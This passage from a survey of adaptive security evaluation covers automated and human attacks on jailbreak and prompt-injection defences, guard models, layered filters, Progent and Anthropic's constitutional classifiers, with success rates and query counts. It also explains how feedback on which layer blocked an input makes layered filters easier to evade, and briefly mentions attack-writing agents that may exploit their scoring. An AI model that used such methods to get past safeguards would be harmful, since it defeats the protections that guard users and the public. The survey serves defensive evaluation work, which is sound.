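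Carlini and colleagues observe that the best single attack often comes close to the combined figure. This is most likely when the attacks are similar. In Al-Najjar and Jelasity's tests, adding a second version of APGD to the strongest one usually changed accuracy by a few hundredths of a percentage point, and by 0.2 points at most. By contrast, Alotaibi and Ahmed tried two unrelated attacks on the guard model, and these succeeded on largely different attempts.

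An attack on a stack succeeds only if a single input reaches the attacker's goal and passes every layer at the same thresholds. If attack A fools the classifier with one image and attack B evades the detector with another, neither has succeeded. The maximum in the formula applies only to complete successes.

The report should also include each attack's settings, such as the number of steps and restarts and the weights tried, along with the results for harmless inputs. For failed attempts, it helps to record which layer rejected the final candidate and by how much. Carlini and colleagues advise against a huge table of similar attacks that nobody adapted to the defence. A short table of different, well-tuned attacks is more useful.

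### What zero successes can establish

Sometimes no attack succeeds. If the true success rate of an attack is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n .$$

For 300 attempts the bound is 0.99%, so the result is compatible with an attack that works about once in a hundred attempts. An attacker who made 100 such attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success.

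The bound holds only if the runs are independent, which is a strong condition. Ten random starts on each of 30 inputs make 300 runs, but if some inputs are harder than others, the ten runs on an input will tend to fail together. In the worst case there are only 30 independent attempts, and the bound is 9.5%. Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack on Llama-2 resisted all 300 attacks, but these were three runs on each of 100 requests. Counting requests instead of runs gives a bound of about 3%.

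The inputs also have to be a fair sample of those the claim covers, and the bound applies only to the attack that produced the result. More attempts make the estimate for that attack more precise, but they don't show how well a different attack would work. The original attack on the ensemble trained to disagree could have been run on a million images without revealing that a better attack would reduce the ensemble's accuracy to zero.

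Random testing is unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. Evaluators run adaptive attacks to search for such failures deliberately, so an unsuccessful attack cannot be treated as a random sample of everything an attacker might do.

### Can a machine do this work?

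Running an evaluation like this by hand takes weeks of expert time, so automating it would help. But Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automated tool, however sophisticated, will ever be able to evaluate robustness comprehensively.

Their evidence came from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that was then the best automated tool. It had evaluated four of the thirteen defences, but only partly succeeded against two that they broke completely. It could not directly test many of the others, including those that reject suspicious inputs. They also offer an informal "no-free-lunch" principle that, for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it.

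The principle is a good reason not to trust a fixed attack, but it is less convincing as an objection to a program that examines each new defence and searches for an attack to suit it. Human experts also work from a limited stock of methods, and Tramèr and colleagues stress that they broke all thirteen defences with existing tools.

The following year, *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) introduced such a program. It divides known adaptive attacks into three kinds of building block: the optimiser and its settings, the loss, and changes to the network that make gradients usable. The program first looks for layers that it can remove or replace with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. It then tries 64 combinations of optimiser, settings and loss on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and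 repeats until one attack remains. It sets aside the images that this attack breaks and searches for another attack on the rest. By default it builds a sequence of three attacks, so the search includes worst-case reporting.

They tested it on 24 defended models. On ten of them, it broke between 3.0 and 50.8 percentage points more images than AutoAttack, and on the others it did about as well, usually in less time. The gains were largest where a defence did something unusual and almost nil for five leading adversarially trained classifiers. On three defences, the results can be set beside attacks that experts had designed by hand:

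| Defence | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Under the automated search | Under the expert attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector by Stutz and colleagues | 77.6% | 39.5%, or 26.9% with eight attacks | 31.6% |
| Network that keeps only its largest activations | 5.4% | 2.3% | 0.16% |
| Yu and colleagues' two conflicting checks | 6.3% | 3.1% | 0% |

For the second row, Yao and colleagues removed the experts' method, to see whether the search could find a substitute. It nearly found one. On the first defence, it beat the designers' own attack when it ran enough attacks in sequence. On the third defence, it found a relatively weak attack that evaded the detector because it did not make the classifier overconfident.

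The tool's results depend heavily on its search budget. With a limit of three seconds per image for each attack, a model that keeps only its largest activations was still 63.6% accurate at a perturbation bound of 4/255. With 30 seconds, accuracy fell to 17.7%. That attack took 38 hours on one graphics processor, after almost 26 hours of searching. An evaluator who had stopped at the default three seconds would have thought the defence reasonably strong. Yao and colleagues accept that their set of building blocks is incomplete and that experts will still have to invent new kinds of attack.

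Language-model agents might be able to do some of that inventing, since they can read a defence's code and write new programs. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 75 implementations of image defences, of which 51 came from real research code and 24 were clean versions written as exercises for students. An agent counted as breaking a defence if it cut accuracy to less than half its normal level.

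The best agent on the exercises, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 18 of the 24 exercises but only 6 of the 51 real defences (9 according to a figure caption in the paper). Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 of the exercises and 11 of the real defences, or about 21%. Since the exercises and the real defences used much the same ideas, most of the difference in success rates must come from the difficulty of working with messy code.

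Carlini, Rando and colleagues split the task into steps, which shows where the agents got stuck. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in a usable form and obtained gradients for 22. A single gradient step worked on 13, and a full PGD attack on 11. The agent never correctly diagnosed the problem when a defence hid its gradients. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version did not have.

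Some of these defences had been broken in earlier papers that the models might have seen in training. Carlini, Rando and colleagues think this made little difference, because giving the model the relevant attack paper did not noticeably help. The low scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do, because they come from models available in early 2025 and were partly due to limited programming skill.

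*Claudini* (2026) reports a more recent attempt in which agents write general attack algorithms for language models, rather than attacking inputs one by one. The agents started with more than 30 published methods and their scores. They write algorithms, test them within a fixed computing budget, study the results and try again. In one setting, the target was OpenAI's guard model GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B. The strongest published method got 19 of 40 held-out harmful queries past it (47.5%), while the best algorithms from two separate agent runs got 30 and 32 past it (75% and 80%).

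The two figures are somewhat inflated because each is the best of up to 100 candidate algorithms on the same 40 queries. The published methods also benefited from selection, though among only 33 candidates, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The other main result is harder to dismiss. Agents developed algorithms on a task with meaningless target text and three unrelated models. The best algorithm then succeeded on all 50 test cases against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist malicious instructions hidden in its input, while the best earlier automated method succeeded on 82%.

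The agents mostly recombined known components and adjusted their settings, and they rarely produced new ideas. They did much worse without the library of earlier methods. When Claude Opus 4.6 started with only one published method, its best loss rose from 0.12 to 2.12 (lower is better), even though it could search the internet. People chose the goal, the score and the starting library, and could step in if an agent got stuck or began to exploit the scoring.

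*Claudini* concludes that automated research of this kind should be the minimum standard for evaluating defences. That seems right, and it is compatible with most of what Tramèr and colleagues argued. Their claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated no longer holds, since programs now find attacks suited to a particular defence and sometimes beat those designed by experts. Their warning about comprehensive evaluation still holds, because although a successful automated search shows that the defence can be broken, a failed one has tested it only with the methods, budget and score that people gave the search.

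The score is the part of a stack evaluation most likely to cause problems. An agent rewarded for getting past a guard model may find inputs that the next layer catches or that no longer produce a harmful answer. The score therefore has to come from the assembled stack, at its deployed thresholds and on inputs the agent has not seen. Neither *Claudini* nor Yao and colleagues tested several separately built detectors together. The closest case is the defence with two conflicting checks, where the automated search reduced accuracy to 3.1% and the experts reduced it to zero.

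## What adaptive tests of language-model safeguards have found

Most parts of an adaptive evaluation are easy to define for an image classifier. Pixels are numbers, the perturbation budget is a distance, and an attack succeeds if the classifier outputs the target label. Each of these is harder to define for a language model, so the attacks, budgets and measures of success all change.

### What changes when the input is text

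A language model reads text as tokens, which can't be changed in small steps the way a pixel's brightness can be changed from 0.50 to 0.52. Gradient attacks compute a gradient on the vectors that represent the tokens, then switch to the nearest real tokens. This switch can undo the improvement calculated from the gradient, because changing one word can completely change the model's behaviour. Nasr and colleagues still consider these attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that write and rewrite text directly.

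As in the tests of SPIN, evaluators have no agreed perturbation budget, because an attacker can phrase a request in any way. The only limit they can state is the search budget, measured in attempts, queries, computation or hours.

Success is harder to establish too. When an attacker wants harmful information, evaluators have to decide whether the reply is harmful and detailed enough to count, and they usually leave this to another language model. A long search makes false successes more likely. A judge that wrongly accepts 1% of failed replies has about an 87% chance of accepting at least one in 200. Nasr and colleagues saw an attacker learn to raise its score in a way that revealed nothing about the defence, and they checked all their successful attacks by hand. Attacks on agents, which are language models that can use tools, are easier to score because a program can check whether the agent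 sent the email or moved the money.

Human attackers also matter more against language models than against image classifiers, because many people are good at finding words that get round a rule, while nobody can work out by eye which pixels to change.

### Twelve defences attacked again

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published attacks on twelve defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Some target jailbreaks, which come from the user, and others target prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in a web page, email or file that the model will read.

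There were four kinds of attacker: a gradient-based method, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write better attacks, an evolutionary search in which a language model revised earlier attempts, and a group of human competitors. All four propose a candidate attack, measure how well it works and use the result to choose the next one. Each defence faced only the one or two kinds that seemed most suitable.

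| Defence | How it works | Success of the automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | 95% or more |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 95% or more |
| RPO | Adds an instruction optimised to resist jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | Every case tried |
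| MetaSecAlign | Does the same, and reports results on agents | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter text with a separate detector | 90% to 94% |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Every case tried |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and looks for repeated actions | 95% |

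The defences faced different tests and protected different models, so the rows are not a ranking. Eight of the defences, including all the filters, were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks with planted instructions.

The AgentDojo results also show how little a static attack can reveal. The benchmark's standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence in place, so any defence tested this way would have scored perfectly. The adaptive search succeeded against the undefended model 75% of the time.

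GPT-5 Mini is also the main exception to the headline result. The search succeeded on 47% of cases with Spotlighting, 49% with PIGuard and 81% with Protect AI's filter, the highest rate for any defence. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger search budget would bring these rates up to those of the other models. This is plausible because the search ran only once per case and its results varied a lot between runs, but they did not test it.

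PIGuard was relatively strong against attacks, but it made the agent much less useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks without a defence and 39% with PIGuard. Protect AI's filter reduced task completion just as much and stopped far fewer attacks. With PromptGuard, the agent still completed 72% of the tasks, but the attack got past the filter 94% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues say that combining several guardrails did not stop their attacks, but they evaluated the defences mainly in isolation. They did test Llama-3.3 70B behind the same external defences as MetaSecAlign, a version of that model with extra training against planted instructions. Comparing the two models' results shows what the training adds to a system that already has an external defence.

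| External defence | Ordinary Llama: success | Median queries | MetaSecAlign: success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 14 | 96% | 37 |
| Protect AI | 94% | 22 | 94% | 61 |
| PIGuard | 61% | 45 | 64% | 93 |
| PromptGuard | 99% | 22 | 95% | 53.5 |
| Model Armor | 82% | 22 | 82% | 70 |
| MELON | 95% | 13 | 84% | 77 |

The training hardly changed how often the attack succeeded, except perhaps with MELON, but the median successful search took two to six times as many queries. These medians somewhat understate the attacker's effort because they leave out failed searches. Even so, the extra layer slowed attacks much more than it prevented them, and an evaluation that reported only success rates would not have shown the delay.

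Some of these tests gave the attacker generous access. Against the filters, the search used the detector's confidence score, which many commercial services would not reveal, as well as its verdict. Knowing the defence's design helped the attacker but was not essential. MELON relies on a hidden second request, and the search succeeded against it on Llama 76% of the time when the attacker did not know about that request, compared with 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of the design.

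### People against the automated search

The human attackers took part in an online competition with more than 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes. They saw the agent's actions in real time, but nobody told them which defence, if any, they faced. At least one person beat every challenge.

Twenty-nine of the challenges given to people matched cases that the automated search had attempted. The search succeeded on 69% of them within 800 queries, while people collectively succeeded on all 29. The comparison favours the people, because a challenge counted as beaten if any of up to several hundred competitors succeeded, while the search had a single run.

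Individual people's results were much closer to the search's. Only three people attempted all 29 challenges. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two challenges more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The competition therefore shows that a large and varied group of people finds attacks that one automated run misses, but it is much weaker evidence that a typical expert beats a good search. Several independent runs of the search would have made a fairer comparison, and Nasr and colleagues expect that they would have improved its results.

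The competition also shows that success rates calculated per submission can be misleading. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against the undefended agent and 23.8% against the same agent behind PromptGuard. The filter is unlikely to have made the agent that much easier to attack. The prizes rewarded the shortest successful text, so competitors who had already beaten the challenge kept submitting shorter versions, which could have inflated the rate. A better measure is whether anyone beat the challenge and how many attempts it took.

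People and programs tend to find different attacks. The two automated methods that breached the same guard model at rates of 3% and 19% also found different attacks. An evaluation that uses only one method will probably miss some attacks that another would find.

### What feedback is worth to an attacker

The number of attempts an attacker needs depends heavily on what the attacker learns from each failure. Suppose a stack has two layers, each of which independently lets through 1 candidate in 100. An attacker who learns only whether a candidate passed the whole stack must rely on luck to find one that passes both layers, which takes 10,000 tries on average.

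An attacker who can see which layer blocked a candidate can work on the two layers separately, which takes about 100 tries for each, or 200 in total. If each of $k$ layers lets through a share $p$ of candidates, this layer-by-layer search takes about $k/p$ tries, while a search without that information takes about $1/p^k$. With three layers that each let through 1% of candidates, that is about 300 tries instead of a million.

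The shortcut works only if the solution for one layer survives while the attacker works on the next. Suppose that only a share $q$ of the new candidates still pass the first layer. The expected number of tries is then

$$\frac1p+\frac1{pq}.$$

| Share $q$ that still passes the first layer | Expected tries when $p=0.01$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 300 |
| 0.1 | 1,100 |
| 0.01 | 10,100 |

In the last row, an attacker who works layer by layer does no better than one who searches blindly. The kind of conflict between layers that SPIN's designers claimed would therefore be especially valuable against an attacker with good feedback. When the layers don't conflict, hiding the feedback is the main thing that keeps the attack difficult.

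The difference also affects how easily an operator can notice an attack. If a service suspends an account after 50 blocked requests, the blind search gets about 200 accounts suspended and the layer-by-layer search about four.

McKenzie and others built a layered pipeline from open models and found that an attack designed to get through its layers in turn succeeded far more often than conventional attacks, especially when the attacker could tell which layer had blocked an attempt. They advise developers to make every refusal look the same and take the same time, so that attackers can't tell which component was responsible. They also recommend testing the whole system against attacks designed for several layers and keeping filter models separate from any that the public can use, because an attacker could otherwise practise on a copy.

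Hiding the source of a refusal gives legitimate users less information about how to rephrase a blocked request, and making the timing identical means slowing every refusal to match the slowest. Services that display a reply while the model is still writing it also reveal information whenever they cut one off midway.

### Restricting what an agent can do

Nasr and colleagues left out one family of defences because their attack would have been certain to fail in most of their scenarios. In these defences, the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, so instructions planted in that text can't change the plan. Nasr and colleagues add that this approach works only for a limited set of tasks. The omission was reasonable for their purposes, but it means the twelve defences they tested don't represent every kind available.

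A related approach lets the agent read anything but limits what it can do afterwards. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested one such system, Progent. An ordinary program checks each action the agent tries to take with a tool against a list of rules and blocks anything the rules don't allow. Clever wording has no effect on that program, so an attacker has to reach the goal through permitted actions or get the rules changed.

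An attacker could in principle change the rules, because a language model writes them and can loosen them as the agent works. Narisetty and colleagues aimed their adaptive attack at this model, since it is the only part of the defence that text can influence. They ran every test three times on AgentDojo, with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the agent.

| Tasks | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
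|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace messages) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (calendar and email) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

By contrast, adaptive attacks raised success from near zero to over 90% against most of the twelve defences. This may well be because a detector has to recognise bad text, and an attacker can always try another wording. If the rules forbid the action the attacker needs, no wording will work unless it first changes the rules.

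However, these figures understate what an adaptive attacker could achieve. An attacker who knows the standard attack can use it too, so an adaptive attack that succeeds less often than the standard one is a weak test. Taking the better attack for each group of tasks gives an average success rate of 4.8%. Counting each case as a success if either attack works, as worst-case reporting requires, could give a higher rate. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that disguising the instruction to fool the model that writes the rules also made the agent less likely to follow it.

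On the banking tasks, the adaptive attack nearly doubled the success rate. Narisetty and colleagues dismiss the rise as within one standard deviation, but at 1.8 percentage points it exceeds both of the standard deviations they report, 0.7 and 1.3. Both success rates are low, and three runs are too few to tell whether the difference is real, but the attack on the rule-writing model may sometimes have worked.

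The workspace tasks don't measure Progent's effect, because the agent ignored the planted instructions even without it. Leaving out these tasks raises the three averages to about 39%, 6% and 4%.

With Progent, the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack also fell, from 45% to 27%, and each task took about 15 times as many calls to a language model. Attack success may have fallen partly because the agent got less done.

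Narisetty and colleagues call their results preliminary. They tested one defence on a weak agent with one handwritten attack template, and they work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle. Progent's designers had reported similar rates, between 0.5% and 4.2%, for their own adaptive attacks with a stronger model. Narisetty and colleagues did not try an attack that used only permitted actions, the obvious way round such a defence. Rules on actions also can't prevent harm done through text, such as when a planted instruction makes the agent give its user a misleading summary.

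### Paying people to break Anthropic's classifiers

Developers have tested layered safeguards on a larger scale, often by offering money to anyone who can break them. Anthropic has published unusually specific figures for its constitutional classifiers. These models learn to recognise forbidden content by training on examples that another model generates from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. In the original design, one classifier checked the user's input and another checked the reply as the language model wrote it.

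Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first large test in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They gave participants ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all such questions. To qualify, the strategy had to get answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. They reasoned that an amateur would need reliable help with many steps, so one lucky answer matters much less.

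Nobody succeeded in about 4,720 hours of total effort, a figure Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They cite "over 3,000" hours to be cautious. One report seemed to meet the standard, but only because a programming error let users see up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. Tests of the classifier alone would not have found that error.

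The prototype that people attacked during those hours took a lot of computation to run and refused far more harmless requests than a later version did. The later version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%, and these modest increases are often quoted beside the hours spent attacking the prototype. Anthropic tested the later version on 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, of which 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% without the classifiers. That was a static test, even though some of the prompts were written with classifiers in mind.

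Anthropic's system did less well in a public demonstration in February 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 serious participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. The system held for the first five days, but in the last two, four people got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, while in real use it could have responded to what it saw. The grader was fairly reliable, and a rerun would have changed 0.26% of its verdicts.

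The main weakness of the original design was that each classifier checked only part of the conversation, and a reply can look harmless without the question it answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that checks both sides, then looked for ways to run it with less compute. They measured robustness by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, which they define as attacks that get sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

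| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Computing cost (original = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Internal probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

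The last row shows the version meant for production. The probe reads the protected model's internal activity, so running it takes almost no extra compute. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this version, and none found a universal jailbreak.

The reduction in cost is large and convincing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the new system adds about 1% to the cost of running one of the company's larger models.

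The improvement in robustness is less certain. The new version may well be more robust, but a single vulnerability is too few to establish it. At the original system's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The two campaigns also tested safeguards on different models, and Anthropic changed some of the questions and the rewards between them.

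Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but the 0.38% was a difference measured on 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues measured a rate of 0.073% for the original design on real traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The two versions in the middle rows refused less than the final one.

No paid participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third version, but according to a footnote, experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A defender who had only the bounty results would have thought that version more secure than it was. The paper doesn't say who found these jailbreaks, though its acknowledgements thank the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and the research group FAR.AI for testing versions of the system.

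In the final system, the probe checks every exchange but can't refuse one by itself. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system refuses an exchange if a weighted combination of the two scores is too high. This keeps false refusals low, but an exchange that the probe scores as harmless gets no further check. The probe therefore has to be very sensitive, and it escalates roughly 110 times as much traffic as the system finally refuses.

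Anthropic argues that internal activity is harder to manipulate than text. The evidence from other detectors is mixed. Zhang and colleagues evaded four detectors that read internal signals, but they had full access to the model. Participants in Anthropic's programme could only send messages, so the results support a claim about outsiders but provide little evidence about an attacker with a copy of the model.

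Attacks that get past the classifiers can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two such attacks to a test of difficult science questions. The model's score fell from its normal 74% to 32% with one attack and 49% with the other. These drops make the answers less useful to an attacker, but the gap between the two scores suggests that better attacks could reduce accuracy less.

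Public institutes have mostly contributed methods so far. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), sets out five principles as a step-by-step plan for developers and outside evaluators. AISI's follow-up, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, works through an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Such guidance is needed because a developer can't tell from a figure such as one vulnerability in 198,000 queries whether to release a model.

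### Measuring the attacker's effort

Nasr and colleagues assume that attackers have plentiful resources, and say that they are not trying to measure how hard a defence is to break. A fair objection is that hardly any real attacker has unlimited time and computation. A developer might add that safeguards are meant to make attacks difficult, and that locks and passwords are useful even though a determined expert can defeat many of them.

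For most of the twelve defences, this objection does not matter, because breaking them took so little work. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 queries with no defence and 14 with either Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching. No plausible limit on the attacker would make a defence effective if it adds only one query. Even the slowest combination of model and defence had a median of 110 queries.

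The objection has more force for a system that holds out for thousands of hours. Reporting only that someone eventually broke it would misleadingly put it in the same category as Spotlighting. The sensible response is to measure the attackers' effort and report it with the result. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends that evaluators fix the number of attempts in advance and report success at each of several budgets.

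Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, which Narisetty and colleagues cite, show why tests should measure attack success at several numbers of attempts. In tests of planted instructions in coding tasks, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The first result alone makes the model look much safer than it is against a persistent attacker. Extrapolating from it would have overstated the risk, because some cases evidently resist many more attempts than others. If every attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred.

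Hours are harder to interpret than attempts. The person who found the one vulnerability in Anthropic's final system reported spending 30 hours on it, but all the participants together spent 1,736. The total is closer to the effort needed to find such an expert through open competition. The participants made 198,000 attempts in that time, or about 114 an hour. Few people can write and read that much, so much of the work was probably automated or repetitive, and another team might do far more or far less searching in an hour.

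Figures for attacker effort can also go out of date. Better tools reduce the time an attack takes, and once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the next attacker needs only minutes. The jailbreak works until the developer notices and fixes the flaw, and a test against unchanging classifiers can't measure how long that takes.
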